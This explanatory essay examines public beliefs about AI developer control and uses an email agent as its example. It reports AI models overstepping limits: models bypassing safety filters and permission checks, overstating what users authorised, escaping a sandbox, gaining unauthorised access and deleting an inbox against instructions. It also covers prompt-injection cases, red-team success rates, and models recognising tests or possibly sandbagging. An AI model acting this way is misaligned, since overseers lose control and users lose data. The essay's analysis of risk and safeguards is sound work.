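# Public beliefs about how far AI developers control their models, and their effect on risky deployment

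## Why people expect a model to behave like ordinary software

People increasingly have to decide how much access to give AI systems, and the decision depends partly on what they think the company behind the system can promise. Suppose someone's AI assistant offers to take over their email, reading what comes in, answering routine messages and clearing out the rest. The person can't inspect the system, but they reason that a large company must have made it safe before selling it, so they connect the account.

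Whether that reasoning is sound depends on developer control, which is how far the company that trains a model can determine what the model will do in use. Someone who believes the company can rule out more failures than it actually can overestimates developer control. "Made it safe" is also vague. It could mean a guarantee, a promise that a behaviour will never occur, or will always occur, under stated conditions, or it could mean only that failures are rare.

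The assistant in this example is an agent, an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running commands or making payments, as well as answering questions. To work in the mailbox, it needs a credential, which is a password, key, token or card number that lets its holder act in an account. It also needs permissions, each of which allows a kind of action or access to a kind of data. A cautious owner might let it read mail but not send any.

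An agent also reads text written by people other than its owner. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may treat the line as an order. If the agent sorts a mailbox, an attacker only has to send an email, because the agent must read each message to sort it. The attacker might use the email to ask for a copy of the latest bank statement.

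### Written programs and trained models

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If an email program moves every message from a certain sender into a folder, its code contains an instruction to do so, and a programmer can find that line and change it. Even people who have never seen any code roughly understand the result, which is that software has bugs, some of them serious, and the company can fix them with an update.

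Developers train a language model rather than writing it in this way. They start with a huge collection of text (FineWeb, one public dataset, holds about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well. This is called pretraining. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the next two steps. Developers train the model further on sample requests with good answers, and then reward the kinds of output that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both steps, together called fine-tuning, change the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining.

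The company then builds a product around the model by adding standing instructions, filters, stored user data and connections to tools such as a mailbox. All of these additions are ordinary software. In an agent, this software turns the model's output into an action, feeds the result back to the model as new text, and repeats the process.

An email agent is part program and part trained model, and the developer controls each part differently. If the surrounding software offers no way to delete mail, the model cannot do it. This is an access limit, a restriction that ordinary software enforces from outside the model, as it does with read-only access and spending caps. If the software does allow deletion and the developer has trained the model to ask first, the model will probably ask.

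### Five expectations that software has taught

Google's *Mental Models*, a chapter of a guide for product designers, notes that people apply what they know about one tool to the next. Someone who can steer a bicycle, for example, knows something about steering a motorcycle. This often helps, but five expectations that work well for ordinary software can mislead people about language models. The difference between the two is less sharp than it first appears, however.

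The most basic expectation is that any fault is in the code. Some faults in an AI product are, because the software around the model has bugs like any other. But a model can also misbehave when the code that runs it works exactly as its programmers intended, because of what the model learned from its training text or from the rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI had been training its models to take on an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for that personality tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them, which nobody at the company had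 intended.

A programmer can look for a fault by reading the program, but a developer who opens a file of model weights finds only numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic's researchers could trace only a fraction of the computation inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nor can developers rely on the model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. When the researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

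Two leading teams have since turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., 2025) reported the change at Google DeepMind, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar one at Anthropic. The Anthropic team now puts more of its effort into monitoring models and finding the root causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

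Developers can sometimes trace a fault to its source even though models are opaque. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin mentions to a reward used in training. Its staff saw that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, then compared training outputs with and without such words. This didn't require them to understand the model's internal workings, but the answer still came some months after the first check. The fault was also unusually easy to look for, because a verbal tic can be found by keyword search, while a tendency to act without permission in rare circumstances cannot.

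People also expect a fault, once fixed, to stay fixed. Old software bugs return often enough that programmers write tests to catch them, but a corrected line of code stays corrected until someone changes it. Retraining a model instead changes how often a behaviour occurs. The developer can measure that change only on the prompts it tried, and has to infer the rest. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but goblin mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. This was partly because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, and a patch that late would have missed a software release too. More surprisingly, although OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI eventually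 added a written instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to limit goblin mentions.

Prompt injection is a higher-stakes example of the same difference. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing input to the database in a way that ensures it is never treated as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them, and David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. David C wrote a post about this because many security professionals with experience of web applications were assuming that the two attacks were alike. Evidently, people with technical knowledge can also expect a model to behave like ordinary software, and their knowledge may even be the reason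 they expect it.

People also expect a program to do the same thing every time. Chat assistants do not, mainly because developers have them choose each token partly at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers can vary even with this randomness switched off. Engineers at the AI company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The texts differed because the software that serves the model adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once, and the order affects the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing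 the number or version of the processors can also alter a model's answers.

Engineers can solve this problem. After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines responsible, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though the new routines were slower (42 seconds against 26 in a test on a smaller model). Unrepeatable answers are therefore not inherent to a trained model. But repeatability would do little for the person with the mailbox, because new mail always differs slightly from old mail, and a model that responds to one wording the same way every time may respond differently to the next.

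Last, a customer can write down what a piece of software must never do, and a programmer can build to that specification. In practice, programmers test most software on some cases without proving that it works in all of them. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is possible for ordinary programs but has been too laborious for most projects, although Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on using language models to make it feasible on a much larger scale. AI developers have no comparable way to build a rule such as "never forwards private mail to a stranger" into a model's weights and show that it holds for every message the model might read. They can only measure a failure rate, the share of cases of a stated kind in which the model does what it should not.

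Developers can steer tone, refusals and much else through training, though imprecisely. They can also rule out some actions entirely with limits that don't depend on the model, and David C advises designers to rely more on such safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. For example, an agent without permission to send email cannot forward a bank statement by email, even if a stranger writes to it asking for one.

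### Whether people hold these expectations

Decades of software updates have plausibly taught people to think of AI this way, but the claim rests mostly on its plausibility, because few studies have directly measured what people believe about developer control. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites the closest finding, from an earlier study of how users pictured an agentic chatbot. They commonly expected rigid, rule-based behaviour, such as decision trees or database lookups, when the system actually chose its tools by probabilistic inference. These users thought of the chatbot as a conventional program, but they may have had no view on what the company could guarantee.

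Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople explain chatbots to themselves. Focus groups can show which explanations exist but are a poor way to measure how many people hold each one. Many users may also have no theory of software to apply to chatbots, and simply assume that somebody is in charge.

Lin calls such informal explanations folk theories, and stresses that researchers and policymakers hold them as well as lay users. The article is conceptual and presents no original data. Lin sorts common errors about language models into six types: that they are mere next-token predictors; that they give the average of the internet; that they copy out their training data; that they remember everything about a user, or nothing; that fine-tuning is a removable safety filter over a neutral core; and that they think like humans, or understand nothing.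 Each has some truth in it, and each comes from conflating two distinct things, such as a model fresh from pretraining and the finished product.

The idea that safety training is a removable filter bears most directly on developer control. Fine-tuning a model for safety changes the same weights that hold its skills, so it can also affect what the model covers, how it writes and what it refuses. The developer therefore can't tighten or test safety training separately, as it could a spam filter, and leave everything else as it was. Some models also have real filters outside the weights, and users can't easily tell the effects of the two apart. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but the model was also trained to censor itself. The developer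 had some control, in that it deliberately trained this behaviour into the weights, but independent groups removed much of it by retraining or editing them. Their versions refused far fewer political questions and kept most of the model's ability.

Lin's distinction between the model and the finished product also implies a limit on what a developer can learn from its own tests. GeneGPT, which connects the model Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Connecting the model to the databases created a different system. By the same reasoning, a company that has tested its model thoroughly in conversation has learned only part of what it needs to know about how the model will behave when it has a credential and access to a full inbox.

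Expecting an agent to behave like a person can also mislead people. Someone who thinks of it as a conscientious secretary may assume that it understands what not to touch, while someone who thinks of it as a program may assume that the company has fixed it. Either person may connect the account to the agent, but they would need different corrections.

### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

Users may think it is safe to let a model into their email because they believe that the developer can control it, that the developer wants to control it, that its answers are accurate, or that they can control it themselves. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the rest.

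What developers publish shows most clearly that a company can want control over its models without fully having it. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes part of the team's job as managing "the risks of unexpected model behavior", and links to an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during the company's evaluations and internal use. Reading this might improve someone's opinion of the company's motives, but it should lower their estimate of its control. People can also distrust AI companies and still overestimate their control, for example by saying that the companies could stop their models from misbehaving tomorrow if they cared to. A survey question about trust in AI companies is therefore a poor measure of beliefs about developer control, and low trust does not show that people understand the limits of that control.

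An agent can be accurate and still act in ways its user doesn't want. An email agent could summarise every message correctly for a year and then obey an instruction that a stranger had planted in one of them. Similarly, a user who knows that chatbots make things up can't infer much from this about what an agent will do with permission to delete data.

Even experts can overestimate their control over an AI agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described giving an agent called OpenClaw access to a real inbox. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox and that Yue had told it to ask for confirmation before acting. It deleted the mail anyway. Yue repeatedly tried to stop it remotely and finally ran to the computer hosting it. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted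 by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

This incident shows that a person can know a great deal about the limits of developer control and still trust their own tests and instructions too much, though one incident cannot show how often this happens. A written instruction to ask first works much like training, by making the wanted behaviour more likely. It also works only while it remains in the text the model is currently processing, which Lin calls contextual memory. An access limit does not depend on the model's behaviour. If the credential had let the agent read mail but not delete it, Yue would have kept the emails whether or not the agent asked.

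## What developers can promise about a model's behaviour

Developers can control some behaviours more than others, so whether someone overestimates that control depends on the behaviour. A developer might be able to influence a behaviour, lower its failure rate, detect failures, correct them later, or guarantee that they never happen. The table applies this scale to one failure, the mail agent forwarding private mail to a stranger.

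| What the developer can do | In the mailbox | A belief that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the behaviour | Training makes the agent more inclined to keep mail private | The agent will keep mail private because the company trained it to |
| Lower the failure rate | The agent leaks mail less often than last year's model did | Leaks are too rare to matter, whatever the agent reads |
| Detect failures | A monitor flags some leaks | The monitor flags every leak in time to stop it |
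| Correct failures later | The company retrains the model or adds a filter after a leak | The same leak cannot happen again |
| Guarantee their absence | Under stated conditions, the agent never leaks mail | None, as long as the conditions hold |

Developers don't have to reach these in order. A company can detect a failure before it knows how to make it rarer. Only a guarantee rules the failure out. With anything less, the user still has to consider how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

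People can overestimate developers' control without believing that developers can guarantee a model's behaviour. For example, someone might put the chance that their agent will obey a planted instruction at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. They accept that the agent could fail, but they underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand. A belief about failure is calibrated when the likelihood it assigns matches how often failure occurs. People can also underestimate developers' control, for example by thinking that companies have no control over their models.

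### How far training lowers failure rates

Developers describe a model's tests and known problems in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two products built on the same weights, with stronger safeguards around Fable. Anthropic tested the model ten times on each of 61 requests that broke the company's rules, such as requests for help with malware. Without Anthropic's product safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of the time. It also helped in 98.4% of runs with 61 requests that sounded suspicious but were allowed. Training had clearly taught the model to tell the two groups apart, but it still complied with harmful requests roughly one time in ten.

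Later models are not always better. In Anthropic's tests on 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 had refused 93.8%. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

Other evidence points to large improvements. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

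In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for better training methods. They chose ten failures, including deception, prompt injection and privacy violations, and a small open model for each. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

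Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

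The more important limitation for developer control is that all ten failures already had good tests. Gains from optimising against a single test did not carry over to others, so the agents needed several tests for each failure. The study is good evidence that developers can make a failure rarer once they can measure it well, though 15% of the gap remained. It is less reassuring about failures that nobody has thought to measure.

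Developers also differ in how often their models guess instead of declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise the limits of that knowledge. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates how often it guessed instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

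GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, so its share of wrong answers across all questions is lower. A model that knew 75% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 60% of the rest would get 15% of all questions wrong. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a far smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, scores 8% in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. In the same results, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, a setting that affects how much work the model does before answering. Google's results suggest that developers can make guessing rare. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found this harder, or they may have put other goals first. This evidence is about accuracy rather than an agent's actions.

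A published rate also depends on how the company measured it. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Someone who saw 2% on that page in September and 59% from Artificial Analysis in November would have two figures for closely related models, and could not take either as the general rate at which those models make things up.

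### Detecting failures and correcting them

Developers also watch for failures while people use their models. OpenAI has added automated monitoring for misbehaviour whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, and says this takes significant computing power. The company still regards training as its main protection and monitoring as an additional safeguard.

Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models and has found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started further agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no sign of a goal of its own. The rate is low, but it includes only incidents that the monitoring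 detected, and detection after the fact can't undo harm such as the leak of a document.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. Much of it relies on reading a model's output, including the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI admitted in the Astra system card, as quoted by the news site Transformer, that if the model secretly tried to underperform on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

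One response is to look at the model's internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, although he presents this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, developers should get better at finding the causes of failures, but they would still need to work out what billions of understandable parts will do together when the model receives an unfamiliar email.

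A developer may also be unable to correct a problem it knows about. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar one from its own testing. Anthropic had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the incidents don't show how often its products behave this way. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier system cards but had not managed to remove them. It has since improved its containment and monitoring, which should make a repeat less likely.

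Developers' own safety claims reflect this partial control. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. The company argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that some catastrophic harms are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In September it raised its estimate of the overall risk from very low to low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in November that the risk was still low. These are all statements of likelihood, and they concern catastrophes rather than smaller failures such as a lost inbox. A company can also promise by contract to pay for damage, but that doesn't change how often the model fails.

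### What a clean set of tests shows

Developers have to rely heavily on tests, but a model that passes every test can still fail more often than most people would guess. For example, a company's email agent could complete 3,000 test tasks without forwarding private mail to a stranger and still do so after release.

If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

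For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An agent that failed more often than that would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in the tests. The tests are good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but they can't distinguish a rate of 0.05% from zero.

Even a 0.1% failure rate matters when an agent acts many times. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and more than 99% over 5,000. An agent that handles 50 messages a day reaches 1,000 in 20 days.

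The 63% is the highest chance consistent with the bound. The true rate may be far lower, and the agent may never fail. A best guess also requires an assumption, made before testing, about which failure rates are likely. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after 3,000 clean tests, put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 actions at about 25%. That assumption is pessimistic for a model trained to behave well, so a reasonable estimate could be much lower. Still, test results alone can't justify treating the chance as zero. The company would need about 300,000 clean tests to lower the upper limit to a 1% chance of any failure over 1,000 actions.

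The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The company learns much less from 3,000 slight variations on 30 emails than from 3,000 separate emails. The mix of tasks has to match what customers' agents will encounter, and the tested agent has to have the same model, instructions and tools as the one customers get. The testers also have to recognise every failure. If any of these conditions fails, the true rate can be above 0.1% even though the arithmetic is correct.

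Promises based on test results also assume that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. This assumption has become less safe because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Transformer reported that Apollo, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, because the model was aware of tests. OpenAI's system card also lists this awareness as a limitation of its tests. Apollo did not show that Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking, but more tests of the same kind would not settle whether it does.

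### When someone is trying to cause the failure

The results of testing an agent on ordinary mail may not hold when an attacker deliberately looks for the rare message that causes trouble and sends it repeatedly. Anthropic points out that someone could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If each of the thousand agents independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, one would obey it on average. But many of them may run on the same model, so an email that works on one is likely to work on others, and the attacker could easily compromise none of them or hundreds.

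Anthropic's September system card shows how much the measured success rate of an attack depends on the number of attempts the attacker gets. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 prompt injection attacks that people had written for public competitions. An attacker with a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and one with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time, or 0.3% on coding tasks alone. Most of the other developers' models that Gray Swan tested had rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Part of this difference reflects what developers did, so it is some of the clearest evidence that developers have real control over prompt injection.

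Another test, also on coding tasks, used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 31 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on an additional safeguard, which checks what the agent reads for planted instructions, the success rate fell to 2.05%, but the attacker still got through in 18 scenarios.

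Anthropic considers this test harsher than real attacks. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers don't usually know the exact setup they face and risk being detected with each attempt. But Anthropic also warns that testing only against known attacks can create "a false sense of security". A user who saw only the 0.3% figure would have little idea how the agent might fare against a more persistent attacker.

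The high rate also had a cause that few users could have guessed. A filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking was passing 95% of the requests in this test to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 9.77% of the attacks on that model succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This does not show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. Even for 369 independent tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the success rate, and these tests were not independent, because the filter had selected them and the attacker was not choosing its attempts at random. The filter had reduced one risk but increased another by sending requests to a more vulnerable model, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

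Anthropic says that any agent that can read private data and act for its user is exposed to prompt injection, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent it. Developers can make these attacks succeed less often and detect some of them, but they can't promise that an agent will never obey a planted instruction.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

The software around a model can provide guarantees that training can't. If the model has a read-only credential, the mail server rejects every request to delete or send mail, whatever the model does. The server applies the same rule every time, so the risk doesn't build up over 1,000 actions or 200 attacks as it does with a trained habit of asking first.

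Some safeguards outside the main model are not access limits in this sense, because they judge each case and sometimes get it wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that combines the check for planted instructions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Using two fallible safeguards still helps, most of all when they make different mistakes. If each independently missed 2% of attacks, only 0.04% would get past both, but an attack that gets past one may well get past the other.

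Access limits also have to be built correctly. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, the models reached the internet because another organisation had misconfigured the test environment. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The guarantee therefore holds only if the limit has no such flaw, it covers every way of taking the action, and the agent can't change it. Engineers can check these conditions much as they check other software, without having to predict what the model will try to do.

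In the UK incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no mistake in the setup to fix. How the access was used depended on the model's behaviour.

An access limit can block an action, but a useful agent must keep some permissions, and the limit can't ensure that it uses them well. A read-only agent can still summarise an email wrongly, and a $50 spending cap won't prevent ten bad purchases of $5 each. An agent that answers routine email must be able to send mail, so its owner has to accept some chance that it will send the wrong thing. The owner could reduce the risk by letting it write only to people in the address book. A stranger could then no longer get a bank statement sent to an unknown address, but the agent could still send it to the wrong contact.

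## What people believe developers can control

Pollsters have often surveyed the public about AI, but they seem never to have asked directly whether a company can guarantee, predict or fix what its model does. Researchers must infer what people believe about this from their answers to related questions, such as how chatbots work, who deserves blame for an accident and whether AI companies deserve trust.

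Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, came closest to asking what people believe developers can control. In its national survey, Americans gave a "split verdict" on whether AI systems can be designed to make decisions in people's best interests. But someone might say no because they think people will never agree on what their best interests are, or yes because they expect a solution in twenty years. Neither answer shows what the person thinks a company can promise about the product it sells today.

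A pollster could measure this belief directly by asking about one behaviour and setting the company's motives aside, as in "If the company did everything possible, could it make sure that its email agent never forwards your private mail to a stranger?" For an agent that reads strangers' messages and can write to anyone, the correct answer is no, so everyone who said yes would be overestimating developer control. The pollster could then ask how many agents out of 1,000 would leak mail in a year, which would help identify people who accept that an agent can fail but greatly underestimate how often it does.

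The questions that researchers do ask are harder to interpret, because people with opposite beliefs about developer control can give the same answer.

| Question | Answer that suggests a belief in strong control | How someone could give it and believe the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| How does a chatbot produce its answers? | It looks them up in a database | Strangers fill the database, as they fill the web |
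| Who is to blame when an AI system does harm? | The developer | The developer sold something it could not control |
| Who controls a chatbot? | The humans behind it | Those humans are mainly its users |
| Do you trust AI companies? | No, they put profit first | They put profit first, and could not make AI safe even if they stopped |
| Which worries you more, people misusing AI or AI acting on its own? | People misusing it | AI often acts on its own, but criminals do more damage with it |

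### How people think a chatbot produces its answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Their analysis focused on attitudes to AI, but they also released the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) used in *How do people think AI works?* to examine what people know about AI.

When the pollsters asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds, 45% said it was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% said it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background wrote each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".

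A developer would have far more control over a chatbot that followed a script or looked up answers in a database than it has over a model that predicts words, which has no list of sentences or answers to check. If a chatbot followed a script, someone at the company would have written every sentence it could produce, so the company could read the script before release, remove anything harmful and promise that the chatbot would never say it. If the chatbot used a database of exact answers, staff could correct a wrong entry, and everyone who asked that question afterwards would get the right answer.

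In total, 66% of respondents chose either the script or the database. That probably overstates how many people picture chatbots in a way that implies strong developer control, because the company need not have written what is in the database. Mishra thinks the respondents who chose the database see chatbots as something like search engines, and few people believe that Google can vouch for every page it finds. Many chatbots also search the web before answering, so anyone who has watched one do this had some reason to choose the database. The script is less ambiguous, because the 21% who chose it described a chatbot whose every word the company controls, although they may never have thought about what follows from that.

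The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% correctly said that the systems had read huge amounts of text, 33% said that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write", and 23% said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. So 56% said that people had put in the rules or answers by hand. The 33% who chose written rules are the survey's most direct evidence that many people think of a model as ordinary software. Older people tended to choose written rules, while Gen Z respondents were the most likely to answer correctly.

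People with no idea how a chatbot works may have picked the option that sounded most familiar. Random guessing among the four accounts of how a chatbot responds would have given each about 25%, so some of the 28% who answered correctly probably guessed. Random guessing can't explain why 45% chose the database and only 6% chose the hidden human, but the survey can't show how firmly anyone held the view they picked.

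People can also know that chatbots make things up without knowing how chatbots work. In the same survey, 51% knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the system has invented. Since 72% chose a wrong account of how a chatbot responds, at least 23% did both. Mishra concludes that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, but this probably overstates the problem, because the question tested knowledge of a technical term. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how often they could trust AI-generated information, 76% said hardly ever or only some of the time. Most people evidently expect errors, but they may still think the company could remove them if it tried.

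Searchlight asked about how AI answers questions, not how it takes actions. A person who thinks ChatGPT looks up its answers may have no view on how an agent decides which emails to delete. People's beliefs may also have changed since August 2025, when about 30% of Searchlight's respondents used chatbots at least sometimes. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 49% used them (described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

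### Whom people blame when an AI system does harm

Experiments on blame give a different kind of evidence, because participants judge a particular event. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with people in the UK and the US. Participants read about an AI system, used by millions, that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

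In the first study, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack a bank. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causality and the user 42, and they also blamed the AI more. In the second study, participants who read that the user had ordered the hack rated the user as the greater cause, at 82 against 62 for the AI. How people judge an AI system therefore depends on who made the harmful decision, and they do not always treat it as a tool that merely carries out someone else's wishes.

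The fourth study added the developer. In one version of the story, a malicious user ordered the hack, and the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but had released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants also rated how likely the harm would have been without each party's contribution. The 81 people who read this version gave these average ratings:

| Party | Causality | Blame | Foreseeability | Likelihood of the harm without this party |
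|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 23.8 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 80.8 | 28.7 |

Although the developer did nothing during the hack, participants held it nearly as responsible as the person who ordered the crime and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome. In the other version, the user asked only for money and then went grocery shopping, and the developer had not done enough security testing. The 78 people who read this version rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes. They rated the user's causality at 38, compared with 51 in a similar story that did not mention a developer. Mentioning the developer hardly changed how people judged the AI.

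Carro and Lagnado draw on the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that people blame someone according to how much control that person had over the harm. Control here covers whether the person acted freely, how directly they caused the harm, and whether they wanted or expected it. If Alicke is right, participants who blamed the developer probably thought it had some control. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control participants thought the developer had, but they suggest that participants may have assumed that humans keep ultimate control over AI.

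A simpler explanation, however, is that participants may have blamed the developer for releasing a system it could not control, just as people blame an owner who lets a dangerous dog off its lead because nobody can be sure what the dog will do. The participants who read about the malicious user thought the harm fairly unlikely without the developer's contribution, which was to release the AI. A company can decide whether to release a model even if it can't predict what the model will do afterwards.

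The stories also suggested that the developer could have foreseen the harm. In one, the developer had discovered the danger, and in the other, experts said that proper testing could have anticipated the failure. The high foreseeability ratings partly reflect what participants had just read.

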